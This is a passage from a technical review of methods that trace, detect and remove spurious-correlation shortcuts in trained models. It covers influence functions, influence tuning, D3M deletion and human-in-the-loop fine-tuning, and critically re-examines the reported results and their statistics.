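To measure the pattern, the researchers plotted the overlap of each training pair against its influence score and fitted a parabola. A large positive coefficient on the squared term means that overlap is high at both ends of the ranking, among the examples that most support the prediction and those that most oppose it. The average coefficients, in thousandths, were:

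| Probes | Coefficient for word overlap |
|---|---|
| HANS, model answers "follows" | 3.28 |
| HANS, model answers "does not follow" | 3.30 |
| 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 |

They conclude that the model detects word overlap in all the HANS pairs, even when its answer goes against the shortcut, and relies on overlap less for ordinary sentences. A simpler explanation is that influence methods tend to retrieve training examples that resemble the probe. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so high-overlap training pairs would rank at the top whether or not the model used overlap to choose its answer.

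A second experiment took HANS pairs whose second sentence followed from the first and added a negation to the second sentence. The overlap coefficient fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the coefficient for negation words rose from −1.13 to 0.27. The researchers interpret this as two competing shortcuts. But adding the negation also reduces the overlap. When "the lawyers saw the professor" becomes "the lawyers did not see the professor", only four of its seven words still appear in the first sentence, so resemblance could explain this result too.

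The paper acknowledges part of the problem, calling a concentration of the attribute among influential examples a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model to have used it. Retraining without the 10% of examples that most supported each prediction lowered the model's confidence by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.1. This shows that the highly ranked examples affect the predictions, but not that they do so because of word overlap. One could test that by removing only the high-overlap pairs from the top of the ranking and comparing the effect with that of removing equally influential pairs with little overlap.

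### Tracing a shortcut to a stage of training

A named shortcut can also be traced to a period of training instead of to individual examples. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would behave if the weight updates from one stage had never happened. For plain gradient descent, the score of a single step t is

score(t) = ∇γ(θ_K) · (I − ηH_{K−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

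Here γ is the behaviour of interest, K is the number of steps, and H is the Hessian of the loss on each step's batch. The last factor is the step's change to the weights. The factors before it estimate how later training enlarged or reduced that change, and the gradient of γ converts the result into a change in behaviour. A stage's score is the sum over its steps. The full version also accounts for momentum and weight decay.

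To look for a shortcut, the researchers replaced the correct label with the spurious attribute. For a CelebA model that predicts blond hair, γ then measures how well the model's output predicts gender. They divided a training run into ten stages, scored each one, and retrained the model without stages chosen by their scores. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of gender by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. They found the same pattern for a language model that detects toxic comments, where references to race, gender or religion are correlated with toxicity in the training data.

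These changes are in the predicted directions, but the likelihood of gender could also fall because the model had learned less about hair. Blond hair and gender are correlated, so such a model would predict gender less well too. Measuring accuracy on hair colour after the same retraining would help to show whether this had happened.

In a separate CelebA experiment with three training stages that used different data, Zhang and colleagues compared the estimated effects on test examples with the effects measured after retraining. The correlation was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. This agrees with their theory, in which the error bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage. The weaker estimates for early stages are a problem for work on shortcuts, since models often learn shortcuts early.

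The method is best suited to training with distinct stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning on a biased dataset. An ordinary spurious correlation is present in nearly every batch of a shuffled dataset, so no stage has distinctive data. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they planted poisoned images in a training set. The scores revealed the poisoned batches when a few batches contained all the poison, but separated them less well when it was spread over the whole run.

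### Can people spot a shortcut that nobody has named?

In all of these tests, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They trained image models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a signal to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that the models relied on the signal, they added it to images that a model had assigned to other classes. More than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, compared with fewer than 10% in normal models.

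They then ranked training images with influence functions. When the probe contained the signal, more of the top-ranked images also contained it if the model relied on it. When the probe lacked the signal, they found no significant difference between the shortcut model and the normal model in the share of top-ranked images that belong to the probe's class. This measure does not capture anything else in the images, so a person might still notice a signal that it misses.

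Two hundred people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some knew about the possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
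|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Influential training images made uninformed participants more cautious about both models, but did not help them tell the two apart. Knowing about the signals did not help either. The only group that rejected the shortcut model knew about the signals and saw concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined feature. Small differences may not show up in medians on a five-point scale, so training images may have helped a little, but not enough to change a typical recommendation.

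The ten-example model suggests why probes without the signal reveal so little. A probe with inputs (1, 0) has a gradient cosine of 0.447 with both aligned and conflicting examples. An influence function separates them, with scores of 0.04 and 0.82 respectively, because the inverse Hessian accounts for how the two inputs are correlated in the training data. But this requires a conflicting example. Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to a whole class of X-rays, which left no conflicting images to rank highly. Their result is therefore less discouraging for datasets such as Waterbirds, where the correlation is imperfect.

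Their conclusion is also contested. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown spurious signals and argues that some may be effective.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

Users must work out for themselves why the top examples in a ranked list are influential. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) automates part of this work for text. Feature attribution highlights the words of an input that matter most to a prediction, and the paper applies the same idea to the influential training examples. One variant takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word of a training example. Another fits a simple word-based classifier to separate the most influential examples from the least influential, and lists the words with the largest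 weights.

The first test used a known shortcut in film reviews, where some reviewers give a numerical rating such as 8/10. Changing each rating r to 10 − r reversed the model's prediction for 34% of the test reviews, so the model was using the ratings. Ordinary feature attribution put a rating among the five most important words for 64% or 78% of reviews, depending on the method. For the six variants that combined feature and instance attribution, the figure ranged from 48% to 99%. The best variant is impressive, but someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not know in advance which one to choose.

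A small user study tested more directly whether people could discover a shortcut. The researchers planted neutral adjectives, first names or gendered pronouns in positive or negative reviews, so that these words predicted the label in training but not in the test set. Nine graduate students saw reviews that the model had misclassified and had to find the planted words. They could also type in their own text and see how the model responded.

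| Shown to the students | Planted words found | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

When shown only influential reviews, most students gave up early. The difference between the other two rows is uncertain with only nine participants, but the first result is low enough to fit the findings of Adebayo and colleagues. The students also had more help than they would in a real investigation, because they knew that the shortcut consisted of particular words.

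Pezeshkpour and colleagues report two discoveries of their own. In a dataset of toxic tweets, they saw nothing unusual in the influential training examples until they highlighted words and symbols in them, including "@", "!", "you" and "white". Masking "white" changed the prediction for 33% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "!" did so for 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Masking shows that the model depends on a word, but not whether that dependence is a mistake. The model may have had good reason to use "white", since "trash" was also highlighted and "white trash" is an insult.

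The second discovery did come from reading the influential examples. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, when the model wrongly answered a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the influential training examples tended to have the same form. Rephrasing these questions as "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. This is a fault in the model, but not a spurious correlation in the usual sense, because the form of the question was not associated with a particular answer in the training data.

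### Grouping probes by the training examples they depend on

An alternative to reading one list at a time is to compare the lists of many probes. Jain and colleagues do this in AUTO-D3M, a version of their data-selection method that uses no group labels. It starts from the idea that a model's predictions for a neglected group depend on different training examples from its predictions for the rest of the class. The discovery step works on one class at a time:

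1. Compute TRAK scores for every validation example in the class, and stack them in a matrix with one row per validation example and one column per training example.
2. Find the first principal component of the matrix, the direction in which the rows vary most.
3. Project each row onto this direction.
4. Split the validation examples at a threshold, chosen so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of them.

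The ten-example model gives a simple case, with influence functions instead of TRAK. Every aligned probe has the same row of scores, with nine of 0.05 and one of −0.11. Every conflicting probe has a row with nine scores of −0.11 and one of 3.17. The rows vary only along the line between these two, so the first component separates the groups perfectly without any labels. Real images vary in many other ways, and any of these could produce the first component instead.

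The researchers applied the method to seven ImageNet classes, holding out a tenth of the training images for validation. They then looked at the images at each end of the component. Pictures of tench, a kind of fish, divided into those with and without a person, and pictures of cauliflower into cooked and uncooked. The table shows how accurately a model with standard training classifies each group, for the four classes with detailed results. The last column is calculated from the balanced accuracy they report, which is the average of the two groups' accuracies.

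| Class | Difference between the groups | Worse group | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Colour of the coat | 22.6% | 71.1% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6% | 82.3% |
| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6% | 92.0% |
| Tench | Person present or not | 78.1% | 92.1% |

The gaps are large, but each class has only 50 test images, so the accuracy for a single group is imprecise. The groups also match difficult subpopulations that earlier studies found in ImageNet by other means. This is good evidence that the method finds real patterns, but it doesn't show that the method can find a bias nobody knew about.

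A gap in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. A person holding a fish is clearly irrelevant to its species, but a wolf's coat colour is part of the animal. The model may do badly on one coat colour because it saw few examples of it, which would be under-representation rather than a spurious correlation. The principal component can't distinguish between these explanations, so someone who knows the subject has to.

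AUTO-D3M needs people at other points too. The researchers named each bias by looking at the extreme images, and sorted the test images into groups by hand to measure the gaps. On MultiNLI, they inspected the components and chose one that separated sentence pairs with and without negation. They had to suspect negation already to make this choice, so the MultiNLI result is a test of a shortcut named in advance. However, the method can split the data without anyone naming the bias, and can pass the resulting groups directly to the deletion step described in the section on retraining.

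AUTO-D3M compares probes with each other, which gives it an advantage over the rankings that Adebayo and colleagues tested. A single list of influential tench photographs might look unremarkable, but comparing a list full of people with one without them makes the difference obvious. This works only if the validation set contains both kinds of image. If every X-ray in a class carried the same hospital tag, no split within that class could reveal it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their own method is that it also needs a validation set with examples that expose the shortcut. Building such a set is hard without some idea of what the shortcut might be.

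## Can a model be trained to give the spurious attribute no influence?

In two small text experiments, a training objective that equalises influence scores made a BERT model rely less on a known shortcut. Han and Tsvetkov call the method influence tuning, and its objective is the confound influence difference (CID) from the previous section. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are fairly clear, but the method needs group labels, and Han and Tsvetkov did not compare it with simpler methods that use the same labels.

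### Influence tuning

Influence tuning trains the network to bring the CID to zero, using a small sample each time:

1. Draw a probe at random from the training set.
2. Draw k training examples, A₁ to A_k, with the probe's label and its spurious attribute.
3. Draw k training examples, B₁ to B_k, with the probe's label and a different spurious attribute.
4. Compute the gradient cosine of each example with the probe, and square the difference between the two averages.

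J = [ (1/k) Σᵢ cos(Aᵢ, probe) − (1/k) Σᵢ cos(Bᵢ, probe) ]²

All the examples share a label, so J does not penalise the network for separating the classes.

Lowering J by gradient descent requires the slope of each cosine with respect to the weights. A cosine is itself made of gradients, so its slopes are second derivatives of the loss. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of the two examples, u₁ and u₂ for the same gradients scaled to length 1, and c for the cosine. Han and Tsvetkov's result can then be arranged as

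∇c = H₁(u₂ − c u₁) / ‖g₁‖ + H₂(u₁ − c u₂) / ‖g₂‖

where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the two individual losses. The formula contains no inverse Hessian, only two Hessian-vector products for each pair of examples.

Training alternates between J and the ordinary loss. On the text-length task from the previous section, Han and Tsvetkov fine-tune on the labels for 50 steps, run a round of influence tuning, and repeat until they have taken about 250 steps on the labels. Each round makes five passes, and each pass uses 75 new probes, with five training examples from each group for every probe. They did not try adding J to the ordinary loss as a penalty, because attribution methods assume a model that has had some normal training.

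### Embedding tuning

A cheaper variant computes the cosine from the gradient of a single row of weights, the row W_y of the last layer that produces the score for the correct label y. If h is the sentence's embedding (the list of features that reaches the last layer), the loss is

ℓ = −W_y h + log Σ over labels y′ of exp(W_y′ h)

Differentiating the loss with respect to W_y gives −h + ph = (p − 1)h, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This is the gradient from the section on attribution methods, so the score for two examples with the same label reduces to the cosine between their embeddings. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore minimise J without Hessian-vector products.

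This score does not include the last layer's weights, so it measures what the network encodes rather than what the classifier uses. Adding a layer to the ten-example model shows the difference. Suppose the new layer multiplies the spurious input by b and leaves the core input unchanged, and the last layer then applies a weight to each. The effective spurious weight is b times the last layer's spurious weight.

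| Model | b | Last-layer weights (core, spurious) | Effective spurious weight | CID from embeddings | CID from all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | (0.328, 0.215) | 0.215 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Spurious input encoded but unused | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Spurious input shrunk but still used | 0.1 | (0.328, 2.15) | 0.215 | 0.08 | 1.89 |

The embedding version of the CID is about 20 times smaller for the third model than for the first, even though the two make identical predictions. The version that uses all the weights does reflect the large last-layer weight, but its value barely differs between the first model and the second, which ignores the spurious input completely.

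Embedding tuning can still work, because a shrunken feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and a weight penalty discourages large weights. If b stays at 0.1 and the last layer is refitted with a weight penalty of strength 1, its weights become (0.494, 0.078). The effective spurious weight falls to 0.008, and the model classifies the conflicting example correctly with a margin of 0.478. The preference for small weights, which earlier favoured the shortcut, now works against it. Without the extra layer, neither variant could change the model, since the cosines would depend only on the inputs.

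A CID of zero is also a weak condition. It holds for every probe whenever the two groups have the same average direction, even if one group lies close to that average and the other spreads widely around it.

If k examples are drawn independently from each group, the expected value of J is the squared CID plus 1/k times the sum of the two within-group variances of the influence scores. Han and Tsvetkov use a small k (3 or 5), so training can lower J partly by making all examples of a class more alike, whatever their spurious attribute. Repeating the experiment with randomly assigned group labels would show how much this effect contributes, but they report no such control.

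### Results on two text tasks

The first task is classifying text by length, tested on 500 sentences in which the added word does not predict the class. The second task comes from the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), which other researchers built to study whether language models learn grammatical rules or superficial ones. The label depends on whether the main verb ends in *-ing*, as in "the boy who hugged a cat is sneezing". The spurious attribute is whether *the* comes before *a*. It matches the label in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences, so only about 15 conflict.

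A model that used only the word-order rule would get 66.7% of the MSGS test sentences right, according to Han and Tsvetkov's own statistics. The test set is therefore less balanced than they suggest when they write that word order and label co-occur randomly in it.

The baseline is adversarial training, which attaches a second classifier to BERT and trains it to predict the spurious attribute. A gradient reversal layer multiplies that classifier's gradient by −1 before it reaches BERT, so the classifier learns to detect the attribute while BERT's features change to make the attribute harder to detect. The table gives accuracy on each test set, averaged over five random seeds. All runs use BERT-base.

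| Training | Text length | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning without the added word | 85.0% | not tested |

On text length, the added word lowers the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by 9 points. Influence tuning recovers half of that loss, and embedding tuning recovers about 70%. Even the highest accuracy, 85.0%, is below the roughly 89% achievable from length alone.

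On MSGS the verb determines the label, so perfect accuracy is possible. If every model correctly classified all the sentences where word order points to the correct label, accuracy on the remaining third, where it points to the wrong one, would be 26% for ordinary fine-tuning, 50% for adversarial training, 65% for influence tuning and 62% for embedding tuning. Influence tuning would still misclassify about one in three of these sentences. Han and Tsvetkov don't report accuracy by group, so we can't check this directly.

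Embedding tuning does slightly worse on MSGS, but the difference is less than a point between averages of five runs and may be due to chance. The suggested explanation is that BERT may encode grammatical rules across all its layers, while embedding tuning scores only the last one.

During each round of influence tuning on text length, the CID fell almost to zero, as intended. It rose again during the next 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because those steps minimise the same loss on the same biased data that produced the shortcut. The final CID was 0.035, compared with 0.093 for ordinary fine-tuning alone and 0.019 for the model that never saw the added words.

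The gain in test accuracy is better evidence of success than the lower CID, which is not independent evidence because J is built from it. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) makes a general case for distrusting influence scores that someone had a reason to shape.

### How strong is the comparison?

Han and Tsvetkov's abstract states that influence tuning significantly outperforms adversarial training. Their significance tests, however, compare each method with ordinary fine-tuning:

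| Compared with ordinary fine-tuning | Text length | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | p = 0.026 | p = 0.179 |
| Influence tuning | p = 0.003 | p = 0.015 |
| Embedding tuning | p < 0.001 | p = 0.042 |

On MSGS, adversarial training's 8-point gain was not statistically significant, so results must vary a great deal between runs. If the significance tests were ordinary unpaired t-tests, the published p-values imply that influence tuning's 4.8-point lead over adversarial training is at most about 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. On text length, the lead is 2.0 points, or about ten test sentences, and its significance can't be determined from the p-values.

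The adversarial training baseline also had two disadvantages. On text length, Han and Tsvetkov searched 108 combinations of settings for influence tuning but only 24 for adversarial training. More fundamentally, the adversary predicts the attribute from the same features that BERT uses to predict the label. On MSGS, anyone who knows the label can guess the word order correctly 99.7% of the time, so any features that predict the label also predict the attribute. Influence tuning avoids this conflict by comparing examples within a class. An adversary trained separately for each class would have been a fairer baseline.

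The bigger gap is that the experiments include no method that simply gives conflicting examples more weight. Almost every MSGS probe is aligned, so the examples with a different attribute come from the 15 or so conflicting sentences. Each round makes three passes with 100 probes and three such examples per probe. Over a full run, each conflicting sentence is drawn more than 200 times, while ordinary fine-tuning uses it three times. Some of the gain may come from this extra exposure and not from the form of J. Reweighting and training that minimises the loss of the worst group need the same group labels as influence tuning, and a comparison with either would have tested this.

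Choosing the settings also requires unbiased data. For text length, Han and Tsvetkov used a development set of 480 sentences in which the added word matched the label only half the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) notes that even methods that assume no knowledge of the shortcut during training tend to rely on a small unbiased set for tuning. But Kirichenko and colleagues showed that such data can also be used to retrain the last layer, which is much simpler than influence tuning.

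### Fewer group labels

Han and Tsvetkov acknowledge that in real applications, such as detecting toxic language, people would have to annotate the suspected attribute. To see how many annotations the method needs, they kept group labels for only a random share of the training set and left the other settings unchanged.

| Training examples with group labels | Text length, influence tuning | Text length, embedding tuning | MSGS, influence tuning | MSGS, embedding tuning |
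|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| 20% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| 100% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

Every figure is higher than the one for ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov say that with 5% to 20% of the labels, both methods still outperform the baselines, but four of the six MSGS figures in that range are below the 83.4% that adversarial training reached with all the labels. Influence tuning also scored 5 points higher on MSGS with half the labels than with all of them, which again suggests large random variation.

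Some of the runs with restricted labels failed to fit even the training set, and the averages exclude them. At least three of the five runs succeeded in each case. Excluding the failures is defensible, since anyone using the method would notice a training accuracy of 50% and start again. But the method is less dependable when labels are scarce, and the averages don't reflect this.

The MSGS result at 5% is also hard to interpret because a random 5% of the training set may contain no conflicting sentences. Such a subset has 250 sentences, so at a conflict rate of 0.3% it would contain fewer than one conflicting sentence on average, and nearly half of such subsets would contain none. The method would then have no examples with a different attribute to compare, and the paper does not explain what happened in that case.

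### A similar objective for images

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) presents a method closely related to embedding tuning, and this method has had the comparison that influence tuning lacks. It trains a network to produce similar features for examples with the same label but different spurious attributes. Unlike embedding tuning, it also pushes apart the features of examples with different labels but the same attribute.

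The method needs no group labels for training. It first trains an ordinary network, with strong regularisation so that the network doesn't memorise the exceptions, and then uses the network's predictions or clusters of its features as a stand-in for the spurious attribute. This stand-in matched the true background for 94.7% of the images on Waterbirds and the person's gender for 84.0% on CelebA.

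They also prove a result that bears on the missing last-layer weights. Within a class, the loss of the worst group exceeds the average loss by at most

B × C × D + a term that shrinks as the groups get larger

where D is the largest average distance between the features of two groups, B is a limit on the size of the last layer's weights, and C limits how steeply the loss can change. Bringing the groups together reduces D, but the guarantee also requires B to stay moderate. In the third model in the table of the ten-example model, a small D comes with a large B.

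The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. Group DRO, which Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues use as a reference, uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Pulling together all examples of a class | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 88.9% |
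| Correct-N-Contrast with true group labels | 90.1% | 89.2% |

With true group labels, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. If embedding tuning behaves similarly, it might do no better than group DRO, though the two experiments differ in data, network and objective.

The second row also shows how much of J's effect comes from making all examples of a class look alike. Doing only this gave no improvement on Waterbirds, so the choice of pairs by spurious attribute matters. On CelebA, making examples of a class look alike accounted for 14 of the 41 points gained.

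The method did less well on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments in which the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.9%, but average accuracy on the test set fell from 92.1% to 81.7%. Group DRO reached 69.8% in the worst group and 89.0% on average. *Out of Spuriousity* uses a similar objective without group labels, pulling together same-class examples from different clusters of the network's features.

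### Human judgement of influential examples

Influence tuning assumes that someone can name the spurious attribute and label it. An alternative is to show people the influential examples and train on their response. Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, did this for a BERT model trained on MultiNLI, with HANS as the test set. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose five probes from the validation set.
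2. Find the 10 or 20 training examples that most reduce the loss on each probe.
3. Ask a person how similar each one is to the probe, on a scale from 1 to 5, where "similar" means that both contain the same kind of misleading cue.
4. Make ten altered copies of the example for each point of the score, by replacing words with synonyms or by translating the text into another language and back.
5. Fine-tune the model on the copies.

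The probes include pairs on which the shortcut fails, so the most helpful training examples should often be ones that conflict with the shortcut, as in the ten-example model. When they are, the procedure in effect gives conflicting examples more weight.

In the three kinds of HANS sentence pair, the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order (overlap), repeats an unbroken stretch of it (subsequence), or repeats a complete grammatical unit of it (constituent). Each cell below gives the accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, then on pairs where it doesn't. Accuracies are averages over three runs with 20 training examples per probe.

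| Fine-tuning | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6%, 1.0% | 100%, 1.3% | 99.0%, 5.7% |
| Hand-picked probes, no human scores | 99.3%, 3.8% | 99.2%, 4.0% | 95.0%, 32.3% |
| Hand-picked probes, human scores | 92.7%, 20.8% | 99.2%, 18.8% | 90.8%, 41.6% |
| Random probes, human scores | 98.1%, 2.1% | 98.5%, 4.2% | 97.2%, 19.2% |

The original model almost always answers that the second sentence follows. Human scores made a large difference when the researchers also picked the probes by hand, raising overall accuracy to 56.7%, 59.0% and 66.2% on the three kinds of pair. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the shortcut remained. Part of the gain also came with a loss of accuracy on pairs where the second sentence does follow. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed close to the original model's.

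With random probes the scores hardly helped. Zylberajch and colleagues explain that most of the pairs were hard to compare because they contained several of the misleading cues or none. Picking useful probes by hand requires already knowing the shortcut, so the method saves annotating the training set but doesn't discover shortcuts. One expert gave all the scores. Without human scores, every example got 50 copies, so the runs with and without scores also differed in the amount of fine-tuning data. Shuffling the expert's scores among the examples would have separated the effect of the scores from the effect of the amount of data.

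Human involvement seems to matter, since fine-tuning directly on the influential examples of random probes gave no overall improvement in these experiments. However, *FastIF* (2020), which introduced that procedure and the fast influence estimates that HILDIF uses, reported a 2.5% improvement on HANS. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, but it shows that the effect is small and fragile.

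People can also correct labels. The survey *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, a system that helps users check new examples whose labels look suspicious. It finds the training examples that caused the suspicion and lets the user relabel the new example, the training examples, or both. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence functions to select automatically labelled examples for annotators to check. Both methods address label noise more than shortcuts.

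### Later models

There appears to be no published replication of influence tuning, and no direct successor that tests it on a model later than BERT. The nearest use of influence scores in a training objective is by Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, who worked with language models of 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their target was toxic text, not a spurious attribute. They also don't differentiate the scores as Han and Tsvetkov do. They compute them once, use them to select the most harmful 2% of the training tokens (words or parts of words), and penalise the model for predicting those tokens:

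loss = −Σ over other tokens of log p + λ Σ over selected tokens of log p

A token's score is its estimated influence on a set of toxic completions minus its estimated influence on a set of harmless ones. Without this subtraction, common words and punctuation tended to rank highly. An analogous subtraction for a shortcut would compare influence on conflicting probes with influence on aligned ones.

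For Llama-3.2-1B trained from scratch, the highest toxicity among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.584 to 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 17.8 to 23.0 and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage falling from 50.7% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning an already trained model with the same loss reduced toxicity by a factor of 3 to 5 while barely reducing fluency.

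Coalson and colleagues found that a model with 160 million weights could be used to select tokens for much larger models, which cut the time to score a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5. Influence tuning can't reuse a smaller model's scores in this way, because it has to recompute them from the current weights at every step.

A correction can suppress a behaviour without erasing it. Researchers estimated a toxicity direction in a corrected model's activations and found that pushing the activations against that direction raised the toxicity score to 1.0.

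Recent work on spurious correlations in larger language models uses other methods. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) claims to remove them while keeping the underlying factors that the model represents. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) changes only the training prompt. In its experiment with Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have a high sentiment score in the training data, and the training prompt includes an instruction to rely on this correlation. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut when the model was tested with an ordinary prompt and the correlation reversed. Prompts that named an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so this method too depends on knowing what the shortcut is.

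## What happens when the responsible examples are removed or reweighted and the model is retrained?

Deleting the training examples with the worst attribution scores and retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 44 percentage points on four datasets. Unlike influence tuning, this approach leaves the training procedure unchanged and needs no group labels for the training set. However, it requires training about a hundred extra models. On one dataset, some of the gain may come from discarding mislabelled images rather than weakening the shortcut.

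### Deletion with D3M

Jain and colleagues call their method Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M). It uses a validation set with group labels and has five steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way and measure its average loss on each validation group.
2. Compute TRAK scores for every validation example and average them within each group. Each training example then has one score per group, which is positive if the example helps the model there.
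3. Combine the group scores into Aᵢ, the weighted average defined earlier, in which a group with loss ℓ has a weight proportional to exp(ℓ).
4. Delete every training example with a negative Aᵢ.
5. Retrain from scratch on the remaining examples.

Suppose the validation set has two groups, waterbirds on water with a loss of 0.1 and waterbirds on land with a loss of 1.2. Their weights are e^0.1 = 1.11 and e^1.2 = 3.32, or 25% and 75% of the total. The table applies these weights to invented scores for three training photographs.

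| Training photograph | Score, birds on water | Score, birds on land | Equal weights | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred gull over the sea | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| Clear gull over the sea | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Gull in a forest | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.40 | +0.65 |

D3M deletes only the blurred gull. With equal weights, it would keep all three examples, because the blurred gull helps the model's performance on birds on water slightly more than it harms performance on birds on land.

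The next table gives the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies. AUTO-D3M replaces the group labels with pseudo-groups that it derives from the scores.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, D3M | Worst group, AUTO-D3M | Balanced, standard training | Balanced, D3M | Balanced, AUTO-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 80.1% |
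| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 80.9% | 81.5% | not reported |

The paper's appendix lists D3M's MultiNLI result as 75.5% instead of 76.0%, a negligible difference. AUTO-D3M keeps most of the gain on all four datasets, but its MultiNLI result is not fully automatic because the researchers chose the principal component by inspection. On the other three datasets, it used no group labels, even to choose settings.

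Balanced accuracy rose on every task, but much of the rise came from the worst group. Subtracting that group's contribution gives the average accuracy for the other groups. On the blond-hair task, the average for the other three fell from 94.8% to 91.4%. The corresponding average fell by about 2 points on CelebA-Age and 1 point on MultiNLI, and rose by 1 point on Waterbirds. Jain and colleagues say their approach can preserve accuracy on data with the original mix of groups, but balanced accuracy doesn't test this.

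D3M also takes a good deal of information from the validation set. In Waterbirds, that set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. The final model never trains on these images, but D3M uses them to choose which training images to keep.

### How many examples should be deleted?

CelebA-Age has about 40,000 training images in the overrepresented groups and 10,000 in the others, so equalising them means discarding 30,000. D3M got its best result after deleting about 10,000. Training on a random subset with equal groups reached 68.5% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 75.6% for D3M. This fits the earlier finding that aligned examples contribute unequally to a shortcut. Deleting only the most harmful ones leaves more data for learning the core attribute than equalising the groups does.

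Jain and colleagues report that the cut-off at zero slightly overestimates the best number of deletions on CelebA-Age. They also describe the saving as a factor of 2.4, which would mean about 12,500 deletions. The overestimate may explain the difference.

The ten-example model shows how the cut-off can go badly wrong. With influence functions in place of TRAK, Aᵢ is −0.05 for each of the nine aligned examples and +1.99 for the conflicting one. The rule would therefore delete all nine. The table shows what happens as the deletions proceed, with the loss averaged over the examples that remain, as ordinary training code would do. (The earlier calculation, in which the model needed six deletions to classify the conflicting example correctly, kept each example's weight fixed.)

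| Aligned examples deleted | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, aligned | Margin, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.328 | 0.215 | 0.758 | −0.102 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.179 | 0.731 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.167 | −0.333 | −0.500 | 0.833 |

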